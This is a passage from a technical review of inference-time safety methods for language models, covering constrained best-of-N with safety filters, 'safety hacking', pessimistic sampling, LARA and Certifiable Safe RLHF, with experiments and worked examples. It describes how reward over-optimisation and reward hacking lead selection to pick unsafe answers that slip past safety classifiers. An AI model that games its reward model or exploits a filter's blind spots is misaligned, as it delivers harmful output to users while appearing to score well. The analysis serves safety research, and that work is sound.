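The threshold was 0.80, and the spread is the standard deviation of a bell-shaped error added to the true reward. In trials where at least one answer passed, constrained best-of-N returned an unsafe one 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% of the time at N = 8,192. The mean true reward of the returned answers fell from 0.786 to 0.200, the true reward of the unsafe answers. When the answer was instead chosen at random from those accepted, the unsafe rate stayed near the contamination of 2.5%.

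The reversal happens because of the difference between the highest rewards among safe and unsafe answers. At N = 8,192, the system accepts about 3,200 safe answers and only 82 unsafe ones. The highest reward is typically about 1.5 among the safe answers, because their errors are small, and about 2.6 among the unsafe ones.

The rate of safety hacking depends strongly on the spread. When the simulated reward model was equally reliable on safe and unsafe answers, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32. When the spread on unsafe answers was 0.6, safety hacking reached 69.7% at N = 8,192. The simulation therefore confirms the mechanism, but it can't show how often real reward models behave this way because the researchers chose the spreads themselves.

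### What happened with a real model

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from three public benchmarks, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. After removing duplicates, they had 714 prompts for testing and 179 for calibration. They sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model released in September 2024. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers at a threshold of 0.95, and Beaver, the *Safe RLHF* reward model, ranked those that passed. They then used a separate classifier from HarmBench to check whether the chosen answer was actually unsafe.

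The system can return an unsafe answer in two ways. In "unsafe-only exposure", every answer that passed the filter is unsafe. In a "competitive win", at least one safe answer passed, but an unsafe one got a higher reward. The table gives both as shares of the cases in which the system returned an answer. It includes repeat runs with a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and with ShieldGemma, a safety filter from Google. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

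| Filter and reward model | N | Unsafe answers returned | Unsafe-only exposure | Competitive wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 256 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 256 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

By N = 256, the system had enough samples to nearly always include a safe answer, but with Beaver it often returned an unsafe one instead. A ranking that always put safe answers first would have cut the unsafe share to 1.6% with the same candidates and filter.

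Skywork partly achieved this. The two Llama Guard runs used the same candidates, filter decisions and HarmBench labels, so the drop from 13.4% to 6.8% comes entirely from the ranking. Among the accepted answers, Skywork gave a larger share of its very high rewards to safe ones than Beaver did.

Beaver's preference is less surprising because the model scores only helpfulness. Llama Guard 3 accepted about 83% of the calibration answers even though every prompt asked for something harmful, so many of the accepted answers were presumably refusals. Such a model would probably rank a refusal below an answer that complies. This suggests that a helpfulness-only reward model is a poor choice for ranking answers to dangerous requests, even behind a filter.

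Beaver's own scores kept rising as N grew, but when Wachi and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini grade the chosen answers, those grades fell. The grades ran from 0, for unsafe or useless answers, to 1, for safe answers that fully met a legitimate request. An operator who watched only Beaver's scores would have thought the system was improving.

The percentages exclude cases in which the system abstained, and abstentions become rarer as N grows. With ShieldGemma, they fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers therefore rose from roughly 10% to roughly 15%, a bigger change than the table shows. Answering more of the difficult prompts could by itself raise the unsafe share, so the comparison with random choice among accepted answers matters. In the main experiment, the gap between constrained best-of-N and random choice widened as N grew. The ShieldGemma evidence is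 weaker because the increase of 2.7 points is modest given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. Wachi and colleagues treat it only as support for the general pattern.

### How far to trust these percentages

The "unsafe" answers in the table are those that the filter accepted but the HarmBench classifier, which is built on the older Llama 2, flagged as unsafe. Some of them may be harmless, and unsafe answers that both classifiers missed aren't counted. The ranking could also amplify the HarmBench classifier's mistakes. If Beaver scores long, detailed answers highly and the HarmBench classifier tends to flag them, the measured unsafe rate will rise with N whether or not the answers are dangerous. Wachi and colleagues don't treat either of their evaluators as ground truth. Human ratings of the winning answers would help show how much of the increase is real.

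The generator was a small model, already two years old in 2026, and a model that refuses more consistently would give the filter fewer unsafe answers to miss. All the prompts were harmful requests, so the 13.4% figure does not measure how often ordinary users would see an unsafe answer. The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable than any single percentage because both reward models were tested with the same candidates and the same judge.

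The theory assumes that the system draws its samples independently and filters them once. Tree search and similar methods instead use the scores to decide what to generate next, which could steer them towards the filter's mistakes. Wachi and colleagues raise this possibility but don't measure it.

### Constrained pessimistic sampling

The proposed remedy keeps the filter but replaces the strict "highest reward wins" rule with a weighted random draw. Wachi and colleagues call it constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes. It is pessimistic in the sense that it doesn't fully trust very high rewards. After filtering, the system limits the rewards of the accepted answers to a fixed range, so that no single score can be extreme, and gives each answer the weight

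> weight = max(0, (reward − k) / β).

The operator chooses β, which sets how cautious the draw is. The system computes the cutoff k so that the weights average 1, then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight.

In the five-candidate example at the start, B, C and D pass a threshold of 0.80 with rewards of 7.5, 7.0 and 4.0. With β = 1, the cutoff is 5.75, and the system returns B 58% of the time, C 42% and D never. With β = 10, the choice is close to even: B 38%, C 36% and D 26%. With β = 0.1, the system always returns B, as constrained best-of-N does.

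The guarantee depends on how strongly a method concentrates on a few answers. For each accepted answer, divide the probability that the method returns it by the probability that a random draw from the accepted answers would. The coverage coefficient C is the average of this ratio squared, taken over the random draw. It equals 1 for random choice and grows as the method becomes more selective. With contamination κ, any method that returns only accepted answers satisfies

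> |probability of an unsafe answer − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

For a contamination of 0.025 and a coverage coefficient of 2, the right-hand side is 0.156, so the ceiling is about 18% regardless of N. But picking the highest-reward answer out of 100 accepted answers gives a coverage coefficient of about 50 if there are no ties, and the formula then allows any probability up to 100%.

Under cPes, the coefficient C is at most 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the reward range. In the simulation, rewards ranged from 0 to 4 and β was 1, so C was at most 5 and the ceiling was about 34%. The same proof shows that each answer's weight is at most 5, which gives a tighter ceiling of five times the contamination, or 12.5%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, with a mean true reward near 0.79. With a less cautious setting of β = 0.02, the rate was 15.2% at N = 8,192.

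None of this removes unsafe answers from the accepted set. Wachi and colleagues show that the share of accepted answers that are unsafe is at most e²/(b²q), where e is the safety model's root-mean-square error, b is the threshold and q is the pass rate. With e = 0.1 and b = 0.95, this bound is 1.4% on a prompt where 80% of answers pass, but 22% on a prompt where only 5% do. A filter can therefore be least reliable on prompts where it rejects almost everything, even if its average error is the same there as on other prompts.

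Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers this bound by only 29% if the pass rate stays the same, and by less if the pass rate falls. The same change quadruples the corresponding bound on the reward lost by rejecting safe answers. Both are worst-case limits, so an operator would still have to measure the real trade-off.

In the language-model experiment with Beaver, cPes stayed closer to random choice than constrained best-of-N did. With Skywork, cPes did worse than constrained best-of-N, the method it was meant to improve, returning unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8%. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, so cPes lost some of that benefit by not always picking the top-ranked answer. The method limits the loss from a bad reward model, but it also reduces the benefit of a good one.

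An operator can check which situation applies by labelling the answers the filter accepts on held-out prompts and counting the safe and unsafe ones at high reward levels. If unsafe answers become rare more slowly than safe ones as the reward rises, a large N is risky. The check provides little evidence about rewards higher than any in the labelled sample. An operator might also choose the reward model partly by how it ranks the filter's mistakes. LARA changes that ranking more directly by subtracting a penalty for predicted harm from the reward.

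### The same failure without a safety filter

Safety hacking is a special case of an older problem. Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model often improves as N grows and then gets worse, because the search starts to find answers that the model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed it by comparing the true reward of best-of-N with that of a better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

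> C/N + e√N,

where e is now the reward model's root-mean-square error on typical answers and C is the coverage coefficient of the better policy, measured against the reference model. The first term falls as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second rises because errors are more likely to be among them too.

The best compromise sets N in proportion to e^(−2/3), which leaves a shortfall proportional to e^(2/3). For an error of 0.001, N is on the order of 100 and the shortfall is on the order of 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N does better in the worst case, although an ideal method could reduce the shortfall to the order of 0.001. Best-of-N falls short of this because N determines both how many answers the system can choose from and how strongly it optimizes for the reward model's score.

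Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two by applying the weight formula above to all answers, with no safety filter. The parameter β controls how far to trust the reward model, while N can be as large as the computing budget allows. The method's performance never drops below a guaranteed level as N grows. Wachi and colleagues added the filter and studied what this kind of caution can do when the filter accepts some unsafe answers.

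In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) partly defend best-of-N, the simpler method. Block also worked on the earlier paper. They measure success by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the reference model, and the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor. The worst cases for average reward rely on rare, very high-value answers, which hardly affect win rate. Sriraman and Block also note that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the more complicated method in accuracy or in the computation it needed.

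In their analysis, a large N still causes reward hacking, and their fix is simpler than a weighted draw. The system ranks the N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. With N = 100 and M = 10, it picks at random from the ten best. Raising N to 1,000 widens the choice to the best hundred, so M limits how strongly the system optimizes for the reward model's score, however large N gets. They also construct cases in which Huang and colleagues' method has a far lower win rate than their own.

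The same rule could easily be combined with a safety filter. No accepted answer would become more than M times as likely as under random choice, so the chance of an unsafe result would be at most M times the contamination. Picking at random from the top half of the accepted answers gives M = 2, so with 2.5% contamination the chance would be at most 5%. Sriraman and Block didn't study this use, and their optimality result doesn't carry over to it, because it is about win rate, which counts a dangerous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a dull one.

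Another approach corrects the rewards themselves. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network reproduces an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's reward. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on reasoning problems with known solutions. The table shows the percentage solved at the best N and at the largest N tried, 512.

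| Test | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward with penalty, best N | Reward with penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K, so the gains in the two lower rows show that some of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar tasks. In those rows, however, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, solving 11.9% and 22.1% of problems at N = 512. This is a sign of how badly the reward model failed on those tasks, and it means the penalty can't fully correct a poor ranking.

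One GSM8K answer that the penalty caught was a long, step-by-step solution to a problem about laundry. It arrived at 50 pounds instead of the correct 100 and ignored the required format. The reward model ranked it near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom.

Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they haven't tested it there. Because it penalizes unusual answers, it should help when the unsafe answers are unusual. In the Qwen experiment, about one accepted answer in eleven was already unsafe at N = 1, so many of the unsafe answers may have been typical for those prompts. The penalty would do little to prevent those.

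### Choosing N

If a large N can do harm, an operator needs a way to choose N. The reward model's scores can't be used for this because they rise with N whether or not the answers improve. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true value of each N from ordinary logs. The operator needs one answer per prompt with a real outcome attached, such as a correct solution or a satisfied user, and must be able to draw more answers from the model. The operator doesn't need the model's probabilities, so the method also works through an API.

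The method weights each logged outcome by how often best-of-N would return that answer relative to how often the model produces it. If a fraction F of the model's answers to a prompt score lower than a given answer, and there are no ties, this ratio is N × F^(N−1). At N = 8, an answer that beats 99% of the others gets a weight of about 7.5, while one that beats half of them gets 1/16. The method also predicts outcomes with a model and corrects the predictions using the logged results, so the estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor. In a synthetic test with deliberately bad predictions, the average error in the estimated value of N = 256 was 0.37 using the predictions alone and 0.003 after the correction.

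Large values of N remain hard to assess because nearly all the weight falls on a few top-scoring answers. In the same test, the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 wide at N = 8 and 0.46 wide at N = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore compute a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over N = 1, adjusted for comparing many values at once. They choose the N with the highest bound rather than the best estimate, and keep N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Given enough logged data, the chosen N is no worse on average than a single sample, at the confidence level the operator chose.

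The study tested the cautious rule on GSM8K, where a choice of N counts as harmful if it leads to fewer solved problems than a single sample would. With Qwen3.5-4B and a reward model that it easily over-optimises, the rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the best estimate, and both did much better than always using N = 256.

In principle, the logged outcome could be a human verdict on safety, and the rule would show whether a larger N makes a filtered system more or less safe. Schweisthal and colleagues haven't tried this. Detecting rare failures would require a very large log, and an average over all prompts could hide a small group of prompts on which a larger N is dangerous. The guarantee is also only relative to a single sample. In the Qwen experiment, 9.1% of the answers returned at N = 1 were unsafe, so an operator who needs a limit on the unsafe rate would have to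 certify that rate separately.

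## LARA and Certifiable Safe RLHF: subtracting a penalty for harm

A safety filter either keeps an answer or discards it. A penalty instead puts a price on harm. The system subtracts some reward for each unit of predicted cost, then returns the answer with the highest remaining score:

> score = r(x, y) − λ c(x, y).

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and the multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. At λ = 0 this is ordinary best-of-N. As λ grows, safer answers with lower reward start to be selected over harmful ones. Choosing λ is the hard part, because the operator usually has a safety limit in mind and has to translate it into units of reward.

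LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation) calculates λ from a limit on average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues proposed it in July 2026 in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (October 2025), instead penalizes only the part of the cost above the limit. Both methods build on Safe RLHF.

### Safe RLHF's constrained objective

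Safe RLHF retrains the language model. In the form that LARA borrows, the problem is

> maximise average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model), subject to average cost ≤ τ.

τ is the cost limit, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. *Safe RLHF* itself uses a limit of zero and adds an adjustable constant to the average cost, so a larger constant makes the limit stricter.

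Training alternates between two steps. The first changes the model's weights to increase reward minus λ times cost. The second adjusts the multiplier λ, raising it when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under. This adjustment is needed because the model keeps changing, and a value of λ that suits the start of training could later put far too much or far too little weight on safety.

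This takes a lot of memory because developers have to train a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model, as Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) point out in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. Their method needs only two models, because a language model trained on human comparisons can replace the separate reward model. Its probabilities already imply a reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant for each prompt.

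LARA still needs a reward model and a cost model, but it leaves the language model alone and calculates λ once, before deployment.

### How LARA finds the multiplier

The derivation starts by moving the constraint into the objective. The result is called the Lagrangian:

> L = average of (r − λc) − β × (KL divergence) + λτ.

L is the original objective plus λ × (τ − average cost), where λ ≥ 0. A policy is any way of assigning probabilities to answers. If a policy's average cost is at most τ, the extra term is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the original objective. The largest L that any policy can reach, g(λ), is therefore an upper bound on the best result possible under the constraint, for every λ ≥ 0. The lowest of these bounds equals that best result if some policy has an average cost strictly below τ. The problem then becomes finding the λ that minimises g.

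For a fixed λ, the policy with the largest L has an explicit formula. Take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp((r − λc)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

> π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − λc)/β) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution, and Z is the number that does the rescaling. To see that nothing beats it, take any other policy q. Rearranging the definition of KL divergence gives, for each prompt,

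> average of (r − λc) under q − β × KL(q, π_ref) = β log Z − β × KL(q, π_λ).

The last KL divergence is zero when q is the tilted distribution and positive otherwise. The left side can therefore never exceed β log Z, and putting this maximum back into L gives

> g(λ) = β × (average of log Z over prompts) + λτ.

We now only have to find one number, λ, instead of searching over every possible policy. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under the tilted distribution. The slope's rate of change is the variance of the cost among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so g is convex and the average cost never rises as λ increases. If the average cost already meets the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. Otherwise the best multiplier, λ*, is the one that brings the average cost to exactly τ.

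Binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that keeps the average cost within the limit. Suppose the reference model gives each of the five candidates from the start a 20% chance, cost is 1 minus the safety score, the limit is 0.20, and β = 1. With no penalty, the tilted distribution has an average cost of 0.42. A search between 0 and 20 starts at λ = 10, which gives 0.11 and is stricter than necessary. The next values are 5, which gives 0.21, and 7.5, which gives 0.15, and the search ends near 5.4. Even at that value, A and E together appear about 42% of the time, although both have costs above 0.20, because the limit applies only to the average.

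Chittepu and colleagues ran this search on 20 answers sampled from the reference model for each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm. The answers need scoring only once, since each new λ changes only their weights. To allow for deployment prompts that differ from the calibration prompts, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values of λ, deliberately erring towards a larger penalty. The computation took about two minutes.

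Solving for λ in this way came from work on training. Du and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by a different Huang and co-workers with using an explicit formula for g to find λ before training the final model. LARA's contribution is to use λ without that final training.

A theorem for LARA shows that the error in the estimated λ shrinks as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but its constants are too large to be useful in practice. Suppose reward and cost both lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers multipliers from 0 to 1. With 20 answers per prompt, one term in the bound on the error in average cost is about 346, although the average cost can't be wrong by more than 2. Bringing that term below 0.1 would take roughly 240 million answers per prompt. The evidence that a small calibration set is enough therefore comes from the experiments.

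### Is the multiplier exact for best-of-N?

The LARA paper says that λ* has an exact interpretation for methods that choose among complete answers, including best-of-N. For methods that steer one token at a time, it claims only a well-motivated approximation. The derivation doesn't support the first claim, because it concerns the tilted distribution, which best-of-N doesn't sample from.

With N = 1, best-of-N returns an ordinary answer from the reference model, and λ has no effect. As N grows, best-of-N becomes more likely to return the highest-scoring answer, while the tilted distribution stays spread across answers by an amount that depends on β. The formula for λ* doesn't include N, and best-of-N doesn't use β. With all five candidates available, best-of-N returns E at λ = 5.2, with a cost of 0.26, and C at λ = 5.4, with a cost of 0.03, so no value of λ gives an average cost of 0.20.

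These jumps average out over thousands of prompts, so best-of-N can come close to the limit even without a theorem that guarantees it. Chittepu and colleagues tested several limits with Llama-3.2-3B and 20 answers per prompt. Lower numbers on their cost scale are safer, and most values here are negative.

| Limit τ | Multiplier from LARA | Average cost of best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
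| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

Best-of-20 met all of these limits, but usually with a larger multiplier than it needed. In most rows where λ is above zero, the cost is about 0.13 below the limit, whereas an exact multiplier would make the two equal. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a multiplier of about 0.42 would have been enough for the limit of −4.00. In the second row, best-of-20 needed no penalty to reach −3.50, since its cost without one was −3.503. The cautious 97.5th percentile accounts for some of the excess, but the table can't show how much of the rest comes from the mismatch between best-of-N and the tilted distribution.

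The paper recommends using at least as many answers per prompt (N) in deployment as in calibration, because with fewer answers the multiplier would be too aggressive. The right multiplier therefore depends on N, which also counts against exactness.

An operator could avoid the mismatch by calibrating best-of-N directly. For each trial λ, the operator would pick the winner for each calibration prompt and average the winners' costs. Binary search still works, because raising λ never replaces a winner with a higher-cost answer from the same set. Chittepu and colleagues plotted nearly this curve when they checked their method on test prompts, but they didn't use it to set λ.

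In the last row of the table, a multiplier of 17 barely lowered the cost further, and a limit of −5.00 was out of reach. Calibration cannot fix this, because best-of-N can choose only among answers that the reference model writes.

### How LARA performed

The main experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers first trained to follow instructions. They set the cost limit τ at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because Llama already had a low average cost and Qwen needed a looser limit. Since the limits were based on what each model could achieve, meeting them doesn't show that either model was safe enough for public use. The calibrated multipliers were 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen.

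For Llama, the researchers compared the methods on 1,024 test prompts from BeaverTails and scored the answers with a reward model and a cost model from Safe RLHF's Beaver family. Among the methods that don't change the model's weights, best-of-20 with λ* had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Without the penalty, best-of-20 returned very harmful answers. With λ = 2, its answers were less helpful than with λ* and only slightly safer. Best-of-20 with λ* was also more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method that learns directly from comparisons, and about as harmless.

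Three methods that steer generation token by token did worse. All were more harmless but less helpful than the model before any safety method was applied. The best, CD-Q, trains a value function to predict the reward and cost of the finished answer. ARGS applies a reward model built for complete answers to partial ones, and PARGS relies on the assumption that every partial answer should have the same label as the full answer it came from. These differences probably explain why CD-Q did better.

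Safe RLHF had the best balance, probably because retraining changes which answers the model writes, whereas LARA can only choose among the original model's answers. After training, Safe RLHF also generates only one answer per prompt, while best-of-20 generates and scores 20. LARA suits an operator who can't retrain the model, or whose safety limit changes often.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to rate helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Safe RLHF came first again, but the ratings for best-of-20 were nearly the same with no penalty, with λ* and with λ = 2.

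Chittepu and colleagues attribute this result to the GPT judge. They conclude that GPT was mostly rating a single overall quality, because its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73 across all the methods and multipliers, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. LARA trades helpfulness against harmlessness, so a judge that merges the two would miss the change. For this reason, they recommend relying on the Beaver scores.

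This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The same GPT judge rated answers from all three token-level methods as more harmless when a larger λ increased the penalty. It could therefore detect the effect of a safety penalty at least some of the time, and the differences among the best-of-20 answers may have been too small for it to detect. A high correlation isn't necessarily an error either, because a person might reasonably rate instructions for a crime as both harmful and unhelpful.

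The Beaver models aren't fully independent of the reward and cost models that LARA used for selection, which came from BeaverTails, a dataset that shares several creators with Safe RLHF. If the two sets of models share mistakes, choosing answers with one set will also raise the scores from the other, which is the over-optimisation described earlier. Human ratings of the answers chosen at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 would show whether the penalty makes a difference that people notice.

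### Why a linear penalty can miss the best safe answer

LARA aims at a limit on average cost. If the operator wants every answer to meet a threshold, the same score can give the wrong result even when λ is perfectly tuned and both models are accurate. The five candidates show this, with λ multiplied by 1 minus the safety score:

| Multiplier | Answer returned | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.35 | A | 9.0 | 0.60 |
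| 2.35 to 5.2 | E | 8.2 | 0.26 |
| 5.2 to 150 | C | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| Above 150 | D | 4.0 | 0.01 |

At a safety threshold of 0.80, which is a cost limit of 0.20, the right answer is B, with a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 0.18. No value of λ gives B the highest score, because B beats E only when λ is above 8.75 and beats C only when λ is below 3.33.

On a graph of reward against cost, the straight line from C to E passes above B, at a height of 7.78 for B's cost of 0.18. Any linear penalty ranks the answers in the order that a straight line touches them as it slides down the graph, and this line always touches C or E before B. B would need a reward above 7.78 to win for some value of λ.

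The best solution under the average limit doesn't use B either. It is the mixture of E and C described at the start, and the linear score correctly identifies these two outputs by rating them equally at λ ≈ 5.2. The penalty solves the average problem rather than the threshold problem, whose answer is B. For an operator who wants the threshold, the smallest safe multiplier returns C, which has half a point less reward than B, even though B was already acceptable.

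### Penalising only the excess

The score in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* removes the penalty from answers within the limit:

> score = r(x, y) − λ × max(0, c(x, y) − d).

Here d is the cost limit. If the cost is below d, the score is just the reward. If the cost is above d, the score is the reward minus a penalty based only on the excess. This is called a rectified penalty.

With d = 0.20, the excess is 0.40 for A, 0.06 for E and zero for B, C and D. A wins at first, and E overtakes it at λ ≈ 2.35, as before. E's score falls by 0.06 for each unit of λ, so it drops below B's 7.5 at λ ≈ 11.7, and B wins for all larger λ.

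Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough multiplier λ keeps any violation within a chosen tolerance ε. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that at least one of the N candidates has a cost of at most d, and that λ is at least R_max/ε. The safe candidate has no penalty, so its score is at least zero. Any candidate whose cost is more than d + ε scores less than R_max − λε, which is zero or negative. The safe candidate therefore outscores it, so the selected candidate's cost is at most d + ε.

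The published version allows rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the proof works only if they are non-negative. If rewards can be negative, a safe candidate could score as low as −R_max, and λ would have to be at least 2R_max/ε, because the bound depends on the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

In the five-candidate example, taking R_max as 9 and ε as 0.05 gives λ = 180, far more than the 11.7 that was enough. The bound is this large because the proof covers the worst case, in which the safe answer has zero reward and the unsafe one has the maximum. The multiplier needed in practice depends on the extra reward per unit of violation. E gains 0.7 over B for a violation of 0.06, so the multiplier is 0.7/0.06, or about 11.7. If E's cost were 0.201, the violation would be only 0.001 and the multiplier would be 700.

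A fixed multiplier in the older, linear method can also provide this kind of guarantee, although Pandit and colleagues say it can't. If an answer wins under the linear penalty, its cost can exceed that of the safe candidate by at most the difference in reward divided by λ. That is no more than R_max/λ, so the same λ gives the same limit of d + ε. The advantage of the rectified penalty is that it can return an answer with a higher reward. At λ = 180, the linear penalty returns D, with a reward of 4.0, and the rectified one returns B, with 7.5.

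A filter gives a stronger guarantee than either penalty. If a safe candidate exists, constrained best-of-N returns an answer with no violation, and the operator doesn't have to choose λ. With a large enough λ, the rectified score selects the same answer as the filter, except when no candidate passes. In that case, the filter abstains, while the penalty returns the highest-scoring answer. If A and E were the only candidates and λ were 20, the system would return E, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

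Adding a fixed refusal to the candidates closes this gap, but only if λ is large. If the refusal has a reward of zero and no cost, E scores 7.0 points higher than the refusal at λ = 20 but lower at λ = 180.

Safety hacking is still possible, because an unsafe answer that the cost model places below d pays no penalty.

### What the tests of Certifiable Safe RLHF measured

Most of the paper is about training, where Pandit and colleagues fix λ at 20 instead of adjusting it and apply the penalty to the average cost of each batch. Averaging still lets safe answers offset unsafe ones, whereas the best-of-N version penalises each answer separately.

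Certifiable Safe RLHF also replaces the cost model with a classifier, trained on answers that people labelled as safe or unsafe, that gives a cost between 0 and 1. The paper argues that Safe RLHF's mixture of labels and comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero merely because other safe answers are safer. In its worked example, the comparisons outnumber the labels by two to one. But Safe RLHF's training formula includes a label term for both answers in every comparison, so the comparisons can't outnumber the labels. With equal numbers, the safe answer in the example gets a cost of −0.45, which correctly marks it as safe.

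Their measurements are more convincing than this argument. On 1,000 test examples from the Safe RLHF data, the older cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model, trained on the same data, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. A limit above zero might have prevented some of the older model's false alarms, but the comparison didn't include one.

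To test best-of-N, Pandit and colleagues drew 80 prompts at random from their dataset, which includes many attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help. For each prompt, they generated ten answers from a model trained with their method and ten from a model trained with Safe RLHF. They used the rectified score to pick the best answer from each set of ten, and one human expert reviewed the selected answers.

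| Training method | Safe | Helpful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 49 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 76 of 80 | 73 of 80 | 73 of 80 |

That is 95% safe for the new method and 61% for Safe RLHF, but the test gives little evidence about how well the penalty works for choosing answers. The same formula ranked both sets, so the difference comes mainly from how the two models were trained. The experiment didn't compare the formula with a linear penalty, a filter or a random choice from the same ten answers. There was also only one reviewer, so we can't tell how often another person would have disagreed.

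Another test in the paper suggests that most of the safety was there before selection, and that choosing among ten answers added very little. When each model wrote a single answer to randomly chosen prompts from the team's evaluation data, people judged 93.6% of the new method's answers safe, and 64.0% of Safe RLHF's. These figures are very close to those for best-of-10. However, the two tests used different prompts, and a sample of 80 is small, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

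A further experiment separates the effect of the cost model from the effect of the penalty used during training. The researchers trained models with all four combinations of cost model and penalty, and each model wrote one answer to each of 200 JailbreakBench prompts. Human reviewers and WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, judged the answers.

| Cost model | Penalty in training | Safe, human reviewers | Safe and helpful, human reviewers | Safe, WildGuard |
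|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Linear, adjusted | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified, fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Linear, adjusted | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Rectified, fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Judged by the human reviewers, changing only the penalty raised safety by 10.5 percentage points, changing only the cost model raised it by 14, and changing both raised it by 34.5. The two changes are evidently more effective together, perhaps because a strong penalty helps more when it is applied to answers that are actually harmful. The order is the same under WildGuard's verdicts, which makes bias among the human reviewers a less likely explanation.

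The penalty's share of the gain may come from the rectified version's fixed multiplier of 20 rather than its shape. In a separate trial of the new method, a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 left many responses to trick prompts unsafe, while a fixed multiplier of 30 brought every response under the limit but made many of them much less helpful. Testing a linear penalty with a fixed multiplier of 20 would have shown whether strength or shape mattered more.

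### A softer choice for unreliable scores

Always returning the top-scoring answer is risky when the scores are wrong, so Pandit and colleagues also describe a soft version of their rule. It picks one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(a × score). A larger sharpness a favours high scores more strongly, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-N as a grows.

With λ = 20, the rectified scores of the five candidates are 1.0 for A, 7.5 for B, 7.0 for C, 4.0 for D and 7.0 for E. At a = 1, the soft rule returns B 45% of the time, and C and E 27% each. At a = 5, it returns B 86% of the time, and C and E 7% each.

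E still exceeds the cost limit, so softening the choice weakens the guarantee. The proof shows only that an answer with a large violation can't rank first, but the soft rule can return answers that don't rank first. Constrained pessimistic sampling, from the safety-hacking study, also chooses at random, but only after removing every answer that the safety model rejects.

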